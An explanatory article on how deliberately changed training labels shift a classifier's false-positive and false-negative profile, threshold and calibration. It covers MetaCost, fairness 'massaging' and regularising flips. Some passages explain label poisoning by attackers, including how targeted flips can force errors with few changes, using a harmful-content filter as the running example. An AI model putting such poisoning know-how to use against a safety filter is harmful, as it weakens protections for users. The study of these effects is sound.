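# Deliberately corrupted training labels: how they shift a classifier's errors and can invalidate its test results

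## What does it mean to corrupt labels on purpose, and what is an error profile?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as messages into "harmful" and "harmless", or scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". It learns from training examples that have already been labelled, usually by people. Deliberate label corruption means knowingly changing some of those labels to incorrect ones. A classifier trained on the corrupted labels makes different mistakes than it would have made with the original ones. Some people corrupt labels to damage a system and others to improve one, using much the same technique.

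Consider a classifier that screens messages for harmful content. Of 10,000 messages, 1,000 are truly harmful. The classifier catches 900 of these and misses 100. It also wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 harmless messages. A confusion matrix sets out such counts by true class and by the classifier's answer:

| | Answer: harmful | Answer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
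| Truly harmless | 450 (false positives) | 8,550 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,350 | 8,650 | 10,000 |

"Positive" means the class the classifier looks for, even if that class is something unwelcome. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls a false negative a miss and a false positive a false alarm.

### Reading the error profile

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly harmless messages that the classifier flags, here 450 out of 9,000, or 5%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly harmful messages that it lets through, here 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is one minus the FNR, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are truly harmful, here 900 out of 1,350, or 66.7%. Accuracy is the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, here 9,450 out of 10,000, or 94.5%.

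The 94.5% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since a program that always answered "harmless" would reach 90%. Accuracy also doesn't show which errors occur. A second classifier could miss 500 harmful messages, wrongly flag only 50 harmless ones, and have the same accuracy. Its FNR would be 50% and its FPR about 0.6%, and a moderation team would not treat the two classifiers as interchangeable.

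They differ in their error profile, which is how a classifier's mistakes divide between false positives and false negatives, and among classes or groups. *FakeSpotter* (2026), which describes a misinformation detector, uses the term in this sense. On short texts, the detector missed 21% of the false claims and wrongly flagged 21% of the true ones, a symmetric profile. With more than two classes, we count false positives and false negatives for each class separately. In the textbook's example, a classifier finds only 13 of 150 trucks among 600 images and mistakes 5 other images for trucks, yet it still correctly labels 76% of the images as truck or not truck. Profiles can also differ among groups of users, which is why *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial text-safety service, covers English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian.

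Precision needs more care than the two error rates, because it depends on how common the positive class is. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the relation, with R for recall and r for the base rate, the share of examples that are truly positive:

precision = R·r / (R·r + FPR·(1 − r))

With R = 0.9, FPR = 0.05 and r = 0.1, this gives the 66.7% above. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the classifier's precision at the same error rates would be about 15%, and more than five in six flags would be false alarms. *SITO* therefore reports precision at assumed base rates of 1%, 5% and 10% alongside the figure from its balanced test set. The balanced error, which is the average of FPR and FNR, does not depend on the base rate. For the message classifier it is 7.5%.

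### Thresholds and the cost of each mistake

Most classifiers estimate the probability that a message is, say, harmful, and answer "harmful" if that probability is at or above a decision threshold, usually 0.5 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but raises more false alarms. *Considering Cost Asymmetry in Learning Classifiers* (Bach, Heckerman and Horvitz, 2006) gives the example of a spam filter, whose users may disagree about how much legitimate mail they would lose for a cleaner inbox. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against FPR at every threshold. The area under it, the AUC, equals the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it measures how well the classifier ranks examples without depending on a particular threshold.

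Where should the threshold go? The standard answer comes from Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, and Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, set out the steps. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, c_FP the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of a miss, and let correct answers cost nothing. Flagging the message has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

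(1 − p)·c_FP ≤ p·c_FN, that is, when p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10. The classifier should then flag a message with a 15% chance of being harmful, even though it is probably innocent. Elkan makes the same point with the example of a bank that refuses a large card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

When correct answers also have costs, the best threshold depends only on how much more each error costs than the correct answer would have. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), which studies detection of the heart condition atrial fibrillation, replaces c_FP with the extra cost of a false positive over a true negative, and c_FN with the extra cost of a false negative over a true positive. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 0.381 to 0.218.

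The rule requires a calibrated model, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. If a model is calibrated, one in ten of the messages it scores at 0.1 are harmful. Changing the training labels disturbs these estimates, so it can change a classifier's errors even when the threshold stays the same. A poorly calibrated model can still rank examples well, and in that case Elkan advises trying different thresholds on data to find one that works.

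Flores and colleagues also show that ranking models by accuracy means assuming that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. They call this assumption unrealistic in most domains. Yet when they surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, they found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

### What a test score estimates

All the rates so far have to be calculated on some set of examples. Using the training examples would make the classifier look better than it is, because it has already adapted to them. Developers therefore divide their data, a step that Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. They use the training set to fit the model and the validation set to choose among models, settings or thresholds. They should use the test set only to measure the finished model.

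Developers keep a separate test set because picking the method with the best validation score makes that score a biased estimate of performance on new data. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains this with a method that classifies an input by a vote of its K most similar training examples. The validation error for any single value of K is an unbiased estimate of the error on new data, but the error for the best-scoring K is biased because that K probably did better partly by luck. A fresh test set removes this bias, but only once. If a developer dislikes the result, tries another method and reuses the same test set, it has become a validation set.

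A test score estimates a model's future performance. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, define the quantity being estimated as the average loss over the population in which the model will work. The estimate is meaningful only if the test examples are independent and resemble draws from that population. In one of their examples, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 units when estimating how the model will perform on a new person. For the message classifier, 1,000 independent harmful messages would put the FNR between about 8% and 12% with 95% confidence, and 9,000 harmless ones would put the FPR between about 4.6% and 5.5%. Collecting more messages narrows both ranges.

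Everything above assumes that the test labels give the true class, and testing on more messages does not correct wrong labels. When the labels may be wrong, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, uses the term "disagreement rate" instead of error rate or "risk" for how often the classifier's answers differ from the test labels.

### Kinds of label noise

The true label, or ground truth, is the class an example belongs to. Original labels are the labels before anyone changed them on purpose, and they may contain honest mistakes. Corrupted labels are the labels after that change.

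Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" whatever their cause, and they classify noise by what the chance of a wrong label depends on. With two classes, the simplest description uses two flip rates: ρ+, the share of positives relabelled negative, and ρ−, the share of negatives relabelled positive. Noise is symmetric when a single rate applies to every example. If one class is rare, even symmetric noise makes that class's label less reliable than the other's. Among the 10,000 messages, a 10% rate would relabel 100 harmful messages as "harmless" and 900 harmless ones as "harmful", so half of the 1,800 messages labelled "harmful" would be harmless.

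Under class-conditional noise, the two rates can differ, but they depend only on the true class. With more than two classes, the rates form a transition matrix, which lists the probability of each wrong label for each true class. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dog, which annotators confuse with a cat more readily than with a fish. Theorists usually require that ρ+ + ρ− be less than 1, though one of the rates may exceed one half. A truly harmful message keeps its "harmful" label with probability 1 − ρ+, and a harmless one gets that label with probability ρ−. When the rates add up to 1, these probabilities are equal, and the label carries no information about the class.

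Under instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the example itself. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) writes the flip rates as functions ρ+(x) and ρ−(x) of the input x, and cites medical images, where poor or difficult pictures are more likely to be mislabeled. Someone can also create this pattern deliberately, for example by relabeling only the borderline messages. The average flip rate could then be 10% even if the rate is 60% among sarcastic jokes and almost zero elsewhere.

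In adversarial noise, an opponent chooses the labels, and the damage they can do depends heavily on whether they also choose the examples. Diochnos uses "noise" only when chance decides which examples are open to tampering, and "poisoning" when the attacker has a budget and picks the targets. Under noise, a learner with enough data can withstand tampering at any rate below one half, provided that it is given an upper limit on that rate and that the correct rule is among those it can learn. An attacker who picks the targets needs to change far fewer labels. Reversing the majority label in one region of the data takes only slightly more than half of the labels there, so for one simple family of classifiers, Diochnos shows that an attacker can force errors on 10% of cases by changing little more than 5% of the labels.

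### What counts as deliberate

None of these categories depends on motive. A tired annotator and a developer's script can produce identical class-conditional noise, and no one can tell from the labels alone which of them produced it.

Deliberate corruption adds to accidental labeling errors, which are already common. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a full review of a well-known collection of scanned documents, which found that 8.97% of the training labels were wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average error rate of 3.3% across ten widely used test sets.

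Real disagreement is different from error. Roughly another 1.5% of the scanned documents fitted more than one category, so a reviewer could not call either label a mistake. Careful annotators may also disagree about how to label "I'll kill you if you're late again". A majority vote will produce a single label, but the annotators in the minority have not corrupted anything, and such a message may have no single true class.

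Deliberate corruption is hardest to distinguish from labeling policy. Suppose a platform tells its annotators to mark a message harmful whenever they are unsure. Annotators who follow the rule falsify nothing, because it widens the class to "harmful or doubtful". Labels that follow this definition are correct as long as the people who train the model, test it and read its scores all share it. Now suppose instead that annotators judge the doubtful messages harmless, and a manager later relabels them harmful to make the model more cautious. The resulting file could be identical to the first, but its labels are corrupted, because someone who reads that the model has a 5% false positive rate will assume that "harmless" still includes the doubtful messages.

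Three groups change labels on purpose. Developers do it to steer a model towards the less serious kind of mistake. Ling and Sheng describe one such method, MetaCost (1999), which relabels each training example using a rule that weighs how serious each mistake would be, then trains an ordinary classifier on the result. Attackers do it to harm or hijack a model that someone else will train, which is called label poisoning. Researchers do it to study label noise under controlled conditions. For example, *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026) added four kinds of noise to the training and validation labels but left the test labels unchanged.

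Outside a planned experiment, that last precaution is easy to miss. Developers often label one pool of data and then split it, so labels changed before the split can end up in both the training and test sets. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets* points out that errors in test labels have been studied less than errors in training labels and have different consequences. The main risk is that the model is judged against the altered labels, so a classifier that matched every test label, including the altered ones, would score higher than one that always predicted the true class.

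## How does changing training labels move a classifier's errors?

Suppose a developer relabels a random 30% of the harmless messages as "harmful" and trains a classifier to agree with the new labels as often as possible. Letting a harmful message through still adds one disagreement with the labels. Flagging a harmless message now adds only 0.4 of a disagreement on average, because flagging it disagrees with the label 70% of the time, while letting it through would disagree 30% of the time. Training therefore penalizes a miss 2.5 times as heavily as a false alarm.

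Of the two equally accurate message classifiers discussed earlier, A misses 100 harmful messages and raises 450 false alarms, while B misses 500 and raises 50. Each disagrees with 550 of the original labels. After the relabelling, A disagrees with about 2,980 labels and B with about 3,220, so training now favours A.

### The threshold shift

A change of threshold describes the same effect. Let η(x) be the true probability that message x is harmful. Assume that the original labels are correct and that the noise is class-conditional. A message can then carry the label "harmful" in two ways. Either it is harmful and keeps its label, which has probability η(x)·(1 − ρ+), or it is harmless and the developer relabels it, which has probability (1 − η(x))·ρ−. The sum is

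corrupted probability = (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·η(x) + ρ−

With enough data, a flexible classifier learns this corrupted probability instead of η(x). At the default threshold it answers "harmful" when the corrupted probability is at least 1/2, that is, when

η(x) ≥ (1/2 − ρ−) / (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)

*Cost-Sensitive Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2018) derives this result for a classifier that maximises accuracy on corrupted labels. With ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 0.30, the right-hand side is 0.2/0.7, or 0.286. A message with a 35% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.545, so the classifier flags it, but would have let it through if trained on the original labels.

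Elkan's rule converts any threshold into the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm, which here is (1 − 2ρ+) / (1 − 2ρ−). The table applies both formulas to the case where one message in ten is harmful and the developer relabels only harmless ones.

| Harmless messages relabelled (ρ−) | Share of the whole data set | Effective threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.500 | 1 |
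| 5% | 4.5% | 0.474 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9% | 0.444 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 27% | 0.286 | 2.5 |
| 44.4% | 40% | 0.100 | 9 |
| 50% | 45% | 0 | unlimited |

Relabelling 5% of the harmless messages as harmful barely moves the classifier's threshold, but high flip rates move it a great deal. To imitate a cost ratio of nine to one, the developer has to corrupt 40% of the data set. A small error is then dangerous, because the classifier marks every message as harmful once half of the harmless messages are relabelled (ρ− = 0.5). Raising the threshold takes fewer changes, since harmful messages are rare. Relabelling 30% of them as harmless alters only 3% of the data set and raises the threshold to 0.714.

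How far the error rates move depends on how many messages lie between the old threshold and the new one. Suppose there are 100, each with a 40% chance of being harmful. Classifier A used to let them all through, missing 40 harmful messages. After the shift to 0.286 it flags all 100, which removes those 40 misses and adds 60 false alarms. Its FNR falls from 10% to 6% and its FPR rises from 5% to about 5.7%. If no messages lay in that range, relabelling 2,700 messages would, in the ideal case, change none of the classifier's answers. This is plausible when the two classes are easy to tell apart. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* uses a standard assumption that only a limited share of examples then lies close to the boundary.

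Relabelling moves the classifier along its ROC curve to a point it could also have reached by changing the threshold, so it does not make the classifier any better at telling the classes apart. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2016) show in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* that the ideal classifiers for the clean and the corrupted data trace the same ROC curve, with different thresholds at each point.

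The equivalence holds for any classifier, not only ideal ones. Natarajan and colleagues prove that a classifier's error rate on corrupted labels is a constant plus a fixed multiple of its cost-weighted error on the true labels. Ranking classifiers by their agreement with the corrupted labels therefore gives the same order as ranking them by cost-weighted error, as it did with A and B.

### Equal flip rates, and rates that add up to 1

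When both flip rates equal ρ, the effective threshold is (1/2 − ρ) / (1 − 2ρ), which is 1/2 for any ρ below one half. Symmetric noise moves probabilities towards 1/2 but never past it. At a 30% flip rate, a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.62 and a probability of 0.4 becomes 0.46, so the ideal classifier gives the same answers as it would with clean labels.

With more classes, the tolerance can be even greater. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculate in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* that if wrong labels are spread evenly over ten classes, the ideal classifier keeps its accuracy until 90% of the labels are wrong, because until then the correct class is still the most common label. The limit can drop to 50% if all the wrong labels for a class are the same.

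When training labels in both classes are flipped at the same rate, the correct decision threshold stays the same only if it was 1/2. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) shows that a threshold of t on clean data corresponds to t + ρ(1 − 2t) on corrupted data, where ρ is the flip rate. Suppose a team uses a threshold of 0.1 because it considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. If 20% of the training labels in each class are wrong, the team should raise its threshold to 0.26. If it stays at 0.1, the classifier will flag every message, because even a message that is certain to be harmless now scores 0.2.

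A developer who knows the flip rates can also reverse the shift without retraining. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give the converse formula, by which a clean threshold of 1/2 becomes

(1 − ρ+ + ρ−) / 2

on corrupted data. With ρ+ = 0 and ρ− = 0.30 this is 0.65. A classifier trained on those labels but thresholded at 0.65 gives the answers that the original labels would have produced at 0.5. For the balanced error and the AUC, the same paper shows that the best classifier is the same on clean and corrupted data, so nobody needs the flip rates to find it.

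All these formulas require ρ+ + ρ− to be less than 1, since at 1 the labels carry no information. Above 1 the term containing η(x) is negative, so the classifier learns the ranking backwards. The labels are then informative again, as *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) points out, and flipping every label in a two-class problem only inverts the signal. But someone who sees only the corrupted data cannot tell that the ranking is reversed. Blanchard and colleagues require the sum to be less than 1 because otherwise swapping the two classes would explain the same data equally well.

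If the fractions of harmless and harmful messages that are relabeled sum to less than 1, the classifier still ranks messages in the same order, but it may misclassify them at the default threshold of 0.5. For example, if the developer relabels 60% of the harmless messages and none of the harmful ones, the sum is only 0.6, yet the classifier flags every message at the default threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.8 restores the original answers.

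### Loss of calibration

A model that has learned the corrupted probabilities is not calibrated to the true classes. With 30% of the harmless messages relabelled, its scores run from 0.3 to 1, and only half of the messages it scores at 0.65 are harmful. Symmetric noise also distorts the scores, even though it does not move the decision boundary. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove this and illustrate it with a small neural network trained on artificial data. Flipping labels with probability 0.2 lowered the network's accuracy on clean test data only from 0.992 to 0.984, but made its predictions much less certain. They also find that "robust" loss functions, which are designed so that label noise does not change the classifier that training aims for, do not guarantee calibration either.

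Reading the score as a probability therefore leads to mistakes, including when a team later revises its misclassification costs and sets a new threshold by Elkan's rule. If the flip rates are known, subtracting ρ− from the score and dividing by 1 − ρ+ − ρ− recovers η(x), but *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that they usually aren't. The usual alternative is to recalibrate the scores on held-out examples, but *LWCal* (2026) finds that standard recalibration methods can be unreliable when the held-out labels are also corrupted. For instance, a model that has learned the corrupted probabilities perfectly already matches the corrupted held-out labels, so comparing the two would reveal no error to correct.

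### Limited data and limited models

The threshold formula describes a learner with unlimited data. Real learners have to detect differences between groups of examples from limited data, and flips make those differences smaller. Suppose 20% of the messages in one group are harmful and 30% in another. After the developer relabels 30% of the harmless messages as harmful, 44% of the first group and 51% of the second are labeled harmful. If the developer relabels 90% instead, the shares are 92% and 93%, and a learner needs a great many examples to tell the groups apart.

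van Rooyen and Williamson (2015), in *Learning in the Presence of Corruption*, bound this loss from both sides. For flips between two classes, their lower bounds on error treat n corrupted labels as worth at most about (1 − ρ+ − ρ−)·n clean ones, whatever the learning algorithm. At ρ− = 0.30, 1,000 corrupted labels are worth no more than about 700. Their guarantee for a learner that corrects for known flips is more pessimistic, and equals the guarantee for about 490 clean labels. At ρ− = 0.90 the two figures are 100 and 10. More data still help at the usual rate as long as the flip rates add up to less than 1, but the developer needs many more of them.

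The result that holds for any classifier assumes that training minimises the number of disagreements with the labels. This is often impractical, so most training methods minimise a smoother substitute, such as the logistic loss, which penalises a confident wrong answer more than an uncertain one. A flexible model can still match the corrupted probabilities everywhere, but a simple model such as logistic regression cannot, because it fits an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the corrupted probabilities in the running example never fall below 0.3. The fitted curve is therefore approximate and depends on where the examples lie, and the boundary may tilt as well as shift.

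Linear models can fail even when the flip rates are equal. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan cite a result of Long and Servedio, who constructed cases where this symmetric noise reduces linear models to roughly random guessing when they are trained with one of a broad family of convex losses. The ideal boundary stays the same in these cases, but training no longer finds it. Natarajan and colleagues cite the squared loss as an exception.

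### Networks that memorise the flips

A large neural network can fail in the opposite way, by fitting the labels too closely. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled 30% of the cats in a training set as objects, then trained an image classifier to separate animals from objects until it matched every training label, including the wrong ones. The network classified about 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, while its predictions for other animals hardly changed, although no label identified which animals were cats. By the threshold formula, the relabelling should have done no harm, because a clear picture of a cat still had a 70% chance of being labelled "animal".

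The simplest case in which changed training labels provably cause errors is a classifier that gives each new example the label of its nearest training example. If a clearly harmless message has only harmless neighbours, and the developer has relabelled 30% of them, the nearest neighbour's label is wrong 30% of the time. A majority vote of five neighbours is wrong about 16% of the time, and a vote of 101 is wrong less than once in 10,000. The threshold formula describes large votes, where the correct labels almost always outnumber the changed ones. A network that memorises its training labels behaves more like the classifier that uses a single neighbour.

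In the example above, relabelling 30% of the harmless messages raised classifier A's FPR from 5% to about 5.7%. A network that reproduced the flipped labels would instead have an FPR of at least about 30%, and many of its false alarms would be on obviously harmless messages.

Moving the threshold would not fix this either. In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) show, in an idealised analysis, that a network that has memorised its labels gives every answer with full confidence, so there are no intermediate scores for a new threshold to separate. They also trained networks on two common image collections, using a standard correction method supplied with the exact flip rates. Accuracy rose at first, but then fell back to the level of a network trained with no correction.

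That early rise suggests when the threshold formula can be trusted. Olmin and Lindsten describe two phases of training: the model first approaches the probabilities in the data, then starts to overfit. Stopping early, or otherwise restraining the model, keeps it closer to the behaviour that the formula describes. Feng and colleagues got closer to that behaviour by training only a simple linear classifier on top of a network that had already learned to represent images.

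### Flips that depend on the example

When the flip rates vary from example to example, the derivation still works at each point, with ρ+(x) and ρ−(x) in place of the constants. Relabelling sarcastic jokes therefore changes the ideal answer only for sarcastic jokes, though a model of limited form may change its answers on other examples too. If the two rates are equal at every point and below one half, the ideal boundary at 1/2 does not move, even if the rates vary between points.

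The pointwise formula also shows how few flips it takes to change an answer near the boundary. If a message has probability η(x) below 1/2 and the developer relabels only harmless examples, the classifier starts to flag messages like it when

ρ−(x) ≥ (1/2 − η(x)) / (1 − η(x))

This requires relabelling about 9% of the harmless messages of that kind when η(x) = 0.45, 17% when it is 0.4, 44% when it is 0.1, and half when the messages are certainly harmless.

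In the earlier example of 100 borderline messages, 40 are harmful and 60 are harmless. Relabelling ten of the harmless ones as harmful brings the "harmful" labels to 50 out of 100, enough to make an ideal classifier flag the whole group. The random method relabelled 2,700 messages to change the same 100 answers. Most of those messages were nowhere near the boundary, so relabelling them didn't change the classifier's answers. The targeted method works only if the developer knows which messages are borderline and the model is flexible enough to treat them as a group.

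Relabeling only one group of messages can also change how the classifier ranks messages, which class-conditional noise never does while the noise rates add up to less than 1. Suppose the developer relabels 30 of the group's 60 harmless messages as harmful, instead of ten. The group's probability of being labeled harmful rises to 70%, above that of untouched messages with a 60% chance of being harmful. No single threshold can then restore the original answers, because the messages less likely to be harmful now have the higher scores.

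Flipping labels near the boundary is an efficient way to change a classifier's answers, but not an especially efficient way to lower its accuracy. Ten flips make the classifier flag the 100 borderline messages, which replaces 40 misses with 60 false alarms and so adds 20 errors. Making it flag 100 certainly harmless messages takes 50 flips and adds 100 errors, which is also two per flip. Borderline messages are also scarce, so someone flipping many labels soon runs out of them. This fits what Oyen and colleagues found when they trained small networks on artificial data. The most harmful flips were concentrated on the clearest examples, far from the true boundary, where they created a new boundary. These flips lowered accuracy significantly even when only 10% to 20% of the labels were wrong.

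## Why would developers mislabel their own data, and does it beat the alternatives?

Many learning algorithms treat every mistake as equally bad, and some give the developer no way to change that. A developer who needs fewer misses can still change the training labels. Flipping labels at random is inefficient, so it is better to work out which ones to change.

### MetaCost

Pedro Domingos published the best-known method of this kind, MetaCost, in 1999. It makes any classifier sensitive to costs and requires no knowledge of how that classifier works. It has three steps:

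1. Draw many random resamples of the training data, train a copy of the classifier on each, and average the copies' answers to estimate how probable each class is for every training example.
2. Give each example the label with the lowest expected cost according to those estimates, whatever its original label was.
3. Train the classifier once more, on the new labels.

Suppose a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. MetaCost then labels a message "harmful" if its estimated probability of being harmful is at least 10%, and "harmless" otherwise. Among 100 messages that each have a 15% chance of being harmful, it changes about 85 labels from "harmless" to "harmful". Among 100 with a 5% chance, it changes about five from "harmful" to "harmless". The final classifier only has to learn which messages meet the 10% threshold.

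The documentation for Waikato's *Metacost*, one implementation of the method, works through a case with three classes, in which some correct answers earn a reward, entered as a negative cost. One training example has estimated probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The expected costs of the three labels are −0.1, −1.1 and 0.3, so MetaCost assigns the example to the second class, although the third is far more likely. With these costs, the third class disappears from the training data, because its expected cost is never lower than that of the first class and the program resolves ties in favour of the first. Elkan gives the general rule that there is never a reason to choose an answer that costs at least as much as another whatever the true class is. But if the costs later change, a model trained on the new labels will have had no examples of the missing class.

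Domingos tested MetaCost on many benchmark data sets, using a program that learns classification rules. MetaCost almost always reduced misclassification costs by a large amount compared with the same program used alone and with two forms of resampling. The method relabels only training examples, and Domingos measured the costs on separate examples with their original labels.

After the first step, the developer already has an ensemble that estimates probabilities, so it would be simpler to apply the cost rule directly to its estimates for new messages. According to Waikato, this should give similar results. The advantage of relabelling is that it produces a single model, which classifies messages faster than an ensemble and which people can read if it is, say, a decision tree.

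### Weights, resampling and thresholds

Elkan shows how to get the same shift by changing how many examples of each class the learner sees. To make a classifier with a default threshold of 0.5 behave as if its threshold were t, the developer multiplies the number of negative examples by

t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.1 this is 1/9, so the developer keeps all 1,000 harmful messages and a random 1,000 of the 9,000 harmless ones. This is cost-proportionate sampling, in which the chance of keeping an example is proportional to the penalty for misclassifying it. Developers who don't want to discard data can instead include each harmful message nine times, or weight it by nine if the learner accepts weights, and all three methods leave the labels unchanged.

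The resulting model's scores are too high because it learned from data in which half of the messages are harmful. Elkan also derives the correction, which in this example divides the odds by nine. A score of 0.5 (odds of one to one) becomes 0.1 (odds of one to nine). The correction assumes that resampling changed only the balance between the classes, not the mix of messages within each class.

Yet Elkan doesn't recommend resampling for the two kinds of learner he analyses. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so a new class balance changes only its estimate of how common each class is. A decision tree grows by choosing the questions that best separate the classes, and the usual criteria for choosing them depend little or not at all on the balance. Pruning, which cuts back the finished tree, is very sensitive to the balance, so Elkan recommends skipping it and smoothing the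 probability estimates instead. He advises developers to train on the data as they are and apply the error costs afterwards.

That analysis does not cover neural networks, but part of the advice applies to any model with good probability estimates, which is to leave costs out of training and apply them when making each decision. This is most useful when costs vary from case to case. In Elkan's illustration, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent card payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. It can use the same model for both payments, and does not have to retrain it if the $20 changes to $30.

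### Relabelling to treat groups alike

Other developers relabel data to change how a model treats different groups of people. If an employer used to favour men, a model trained on its hiring records will probably do the same, and deleting the column for sex may not help. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on US census records to predict who had a high income. It predicted a high income for a larger share of men than of women, with a gap of 16.48 percentage points. Without the column for sex, the gap was 16.65 points, since other columns contained much the same information.

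Their remedy, "massaging", changes labels until the gap in the training data is zero. A ranking model first scores every training example. The developer then promotes the highest-scoring negatives in the disadvantaged group to positive and demotes the same number of the lowest-scoring positives in the favoured group. The total number of positives stays the same, and the changes fall on borderline cases. The number of pairs to change is

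gap × (size of group 1) × (size of group 2) / (total size)

In their small example, an employer accepted four of five men and two of five women, a gap of 40 points. By the formula, one pair of labels must change. The developer promotes the rejected woman with the highest score, 40%, and demotes the accepted man with the lowest, 69%. Both groups then have three of five accepted. The census data contain 16,192 women and 32,650 men, and the gap in the original labels is 19.45 points. Closing it takes about 2,100 pairs, or 8.6% of all the labels.

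Kamiran and Calders scored every model on unaltered test data. With nearest-neighbour classifiers, massaging kept the gap below about 4 points at an accuracy of roughly 80% to 82%. Both figures rose with the number of neighbours, probably because larger votes reproduce fewer of the changed labels. They also tried preferential sampling, which duplicates or removes borderline examples without changing any labels. With a decision tree, this reduced the gap from 16.48 to 3.32 points and accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Massaging and preferential sampling gave the best combinations of high accuracy and a small gap, so relabelling had no clear advantage over a method that leaves labels alone.

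Moving the threshold is less suitable here. A separate threshold for each group would close the gap, but applying it would require knowing each person's sex, which Kamiran and Calders want to avoid, partly for legal reasons. Reweighting requires that information only during training. In the example of ten applicants, it counts each accepted woman 1.5 times and each rejected man twice.

Later work has not shown relabelling to be clearly better than the alternatives. *Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that looks for labels that are probably wrong and changes only those whose correction would also bring the groups' label rates closer together. The researchers started with bank-account fraud data, removed any link between age group and fraud, and then deliberately mislabelled some applicants in one age group. They trained models on the repaired labels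 and tested them on clean ones. These models were about as fair as those trained with prevalence sampling, which equalises the groups' fraud rates by resampling and changes no labels.

Neither method made the labels much more accurate. When the team mislabelled 10% of the legitimate applicants in one of the two equally large groups, about 95% of all labels were correct before any repair. The figure was 96.1% after Fair-OBNC and 94.9% after massaging. Fair-OBNC also changed 23% of the real fraud cases in the mislabelled group to "legitimate", although the team had not tampered with any fraud labels in that test.

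Massaging did worse in the finished models. The team flagged the 1% of applicants with the highest scores, and all of them were applicants whom massaging had promoted. None came from the other group, so the ratio between the groups' flag rates, which should be 1, fell to zero. Balancing labels across the whole training set doesn't guarantee balanced results at a strict threshold.

Thandri and Pradhan (2025), in *Label Flipping for Group Fairness*, choose which labels to flip by estimating how much each flip would change the gap between groups. To avoid retraining the model for every candidate flip, they use influence functions, which approximate how a trained model would change if one training example changed. On a data set of criminal defendants, picking the next label to flip took 2.44 seconds, compared with 576 seconds with retraining. For most of their data sets, flipping fewer than 5%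 of the training labels closed the gap, while random flipping needed close to 50%.

The flips reduced accuracy by between 4.8% and 44%, depending on the method used to choose them. Thandri and Pradhan describe the flipped examples as potentially mislabelled, but narrowing the gap is not evidence that the original label was wrong. They flipped only training labels and measured fairness on a test set with its original labels. However, they define the problem as choosing flips that reduce the gap on that same test set. If they also chose the flips using the test set, it served as a validation set, and the gap on new data could be larger.

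### Flipping labels to prevent overfitting

Some researchers flip labels without wanting to favour either class. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, show that random flips can keep a model from becoming overconfident. Flipping each label with probability ρ has the same effect as replacing it with a coin toss with probability 2ρ. For any fixed classifier, the average loss on the flipped labels is therefore

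(1 − 2ρ) × (L + λR), where λ = 2ρ / (1 − 2ρ)

L is the loss on the true labels, and R is the loss the classifier would have if every label were chosen by a coin toss. R is high when the classifier makes confident predictions, so flipping labels acts as a penalty on confidence. The penalty's weight relative to L is 0.11 at a 5% flip rate and 0.67 at 20%. The penalty helps most when a straight line separates the two classes perfectly, because logistic regression can then always lower its loss by becoming more confident, and without a penalty its coefficients never converge.

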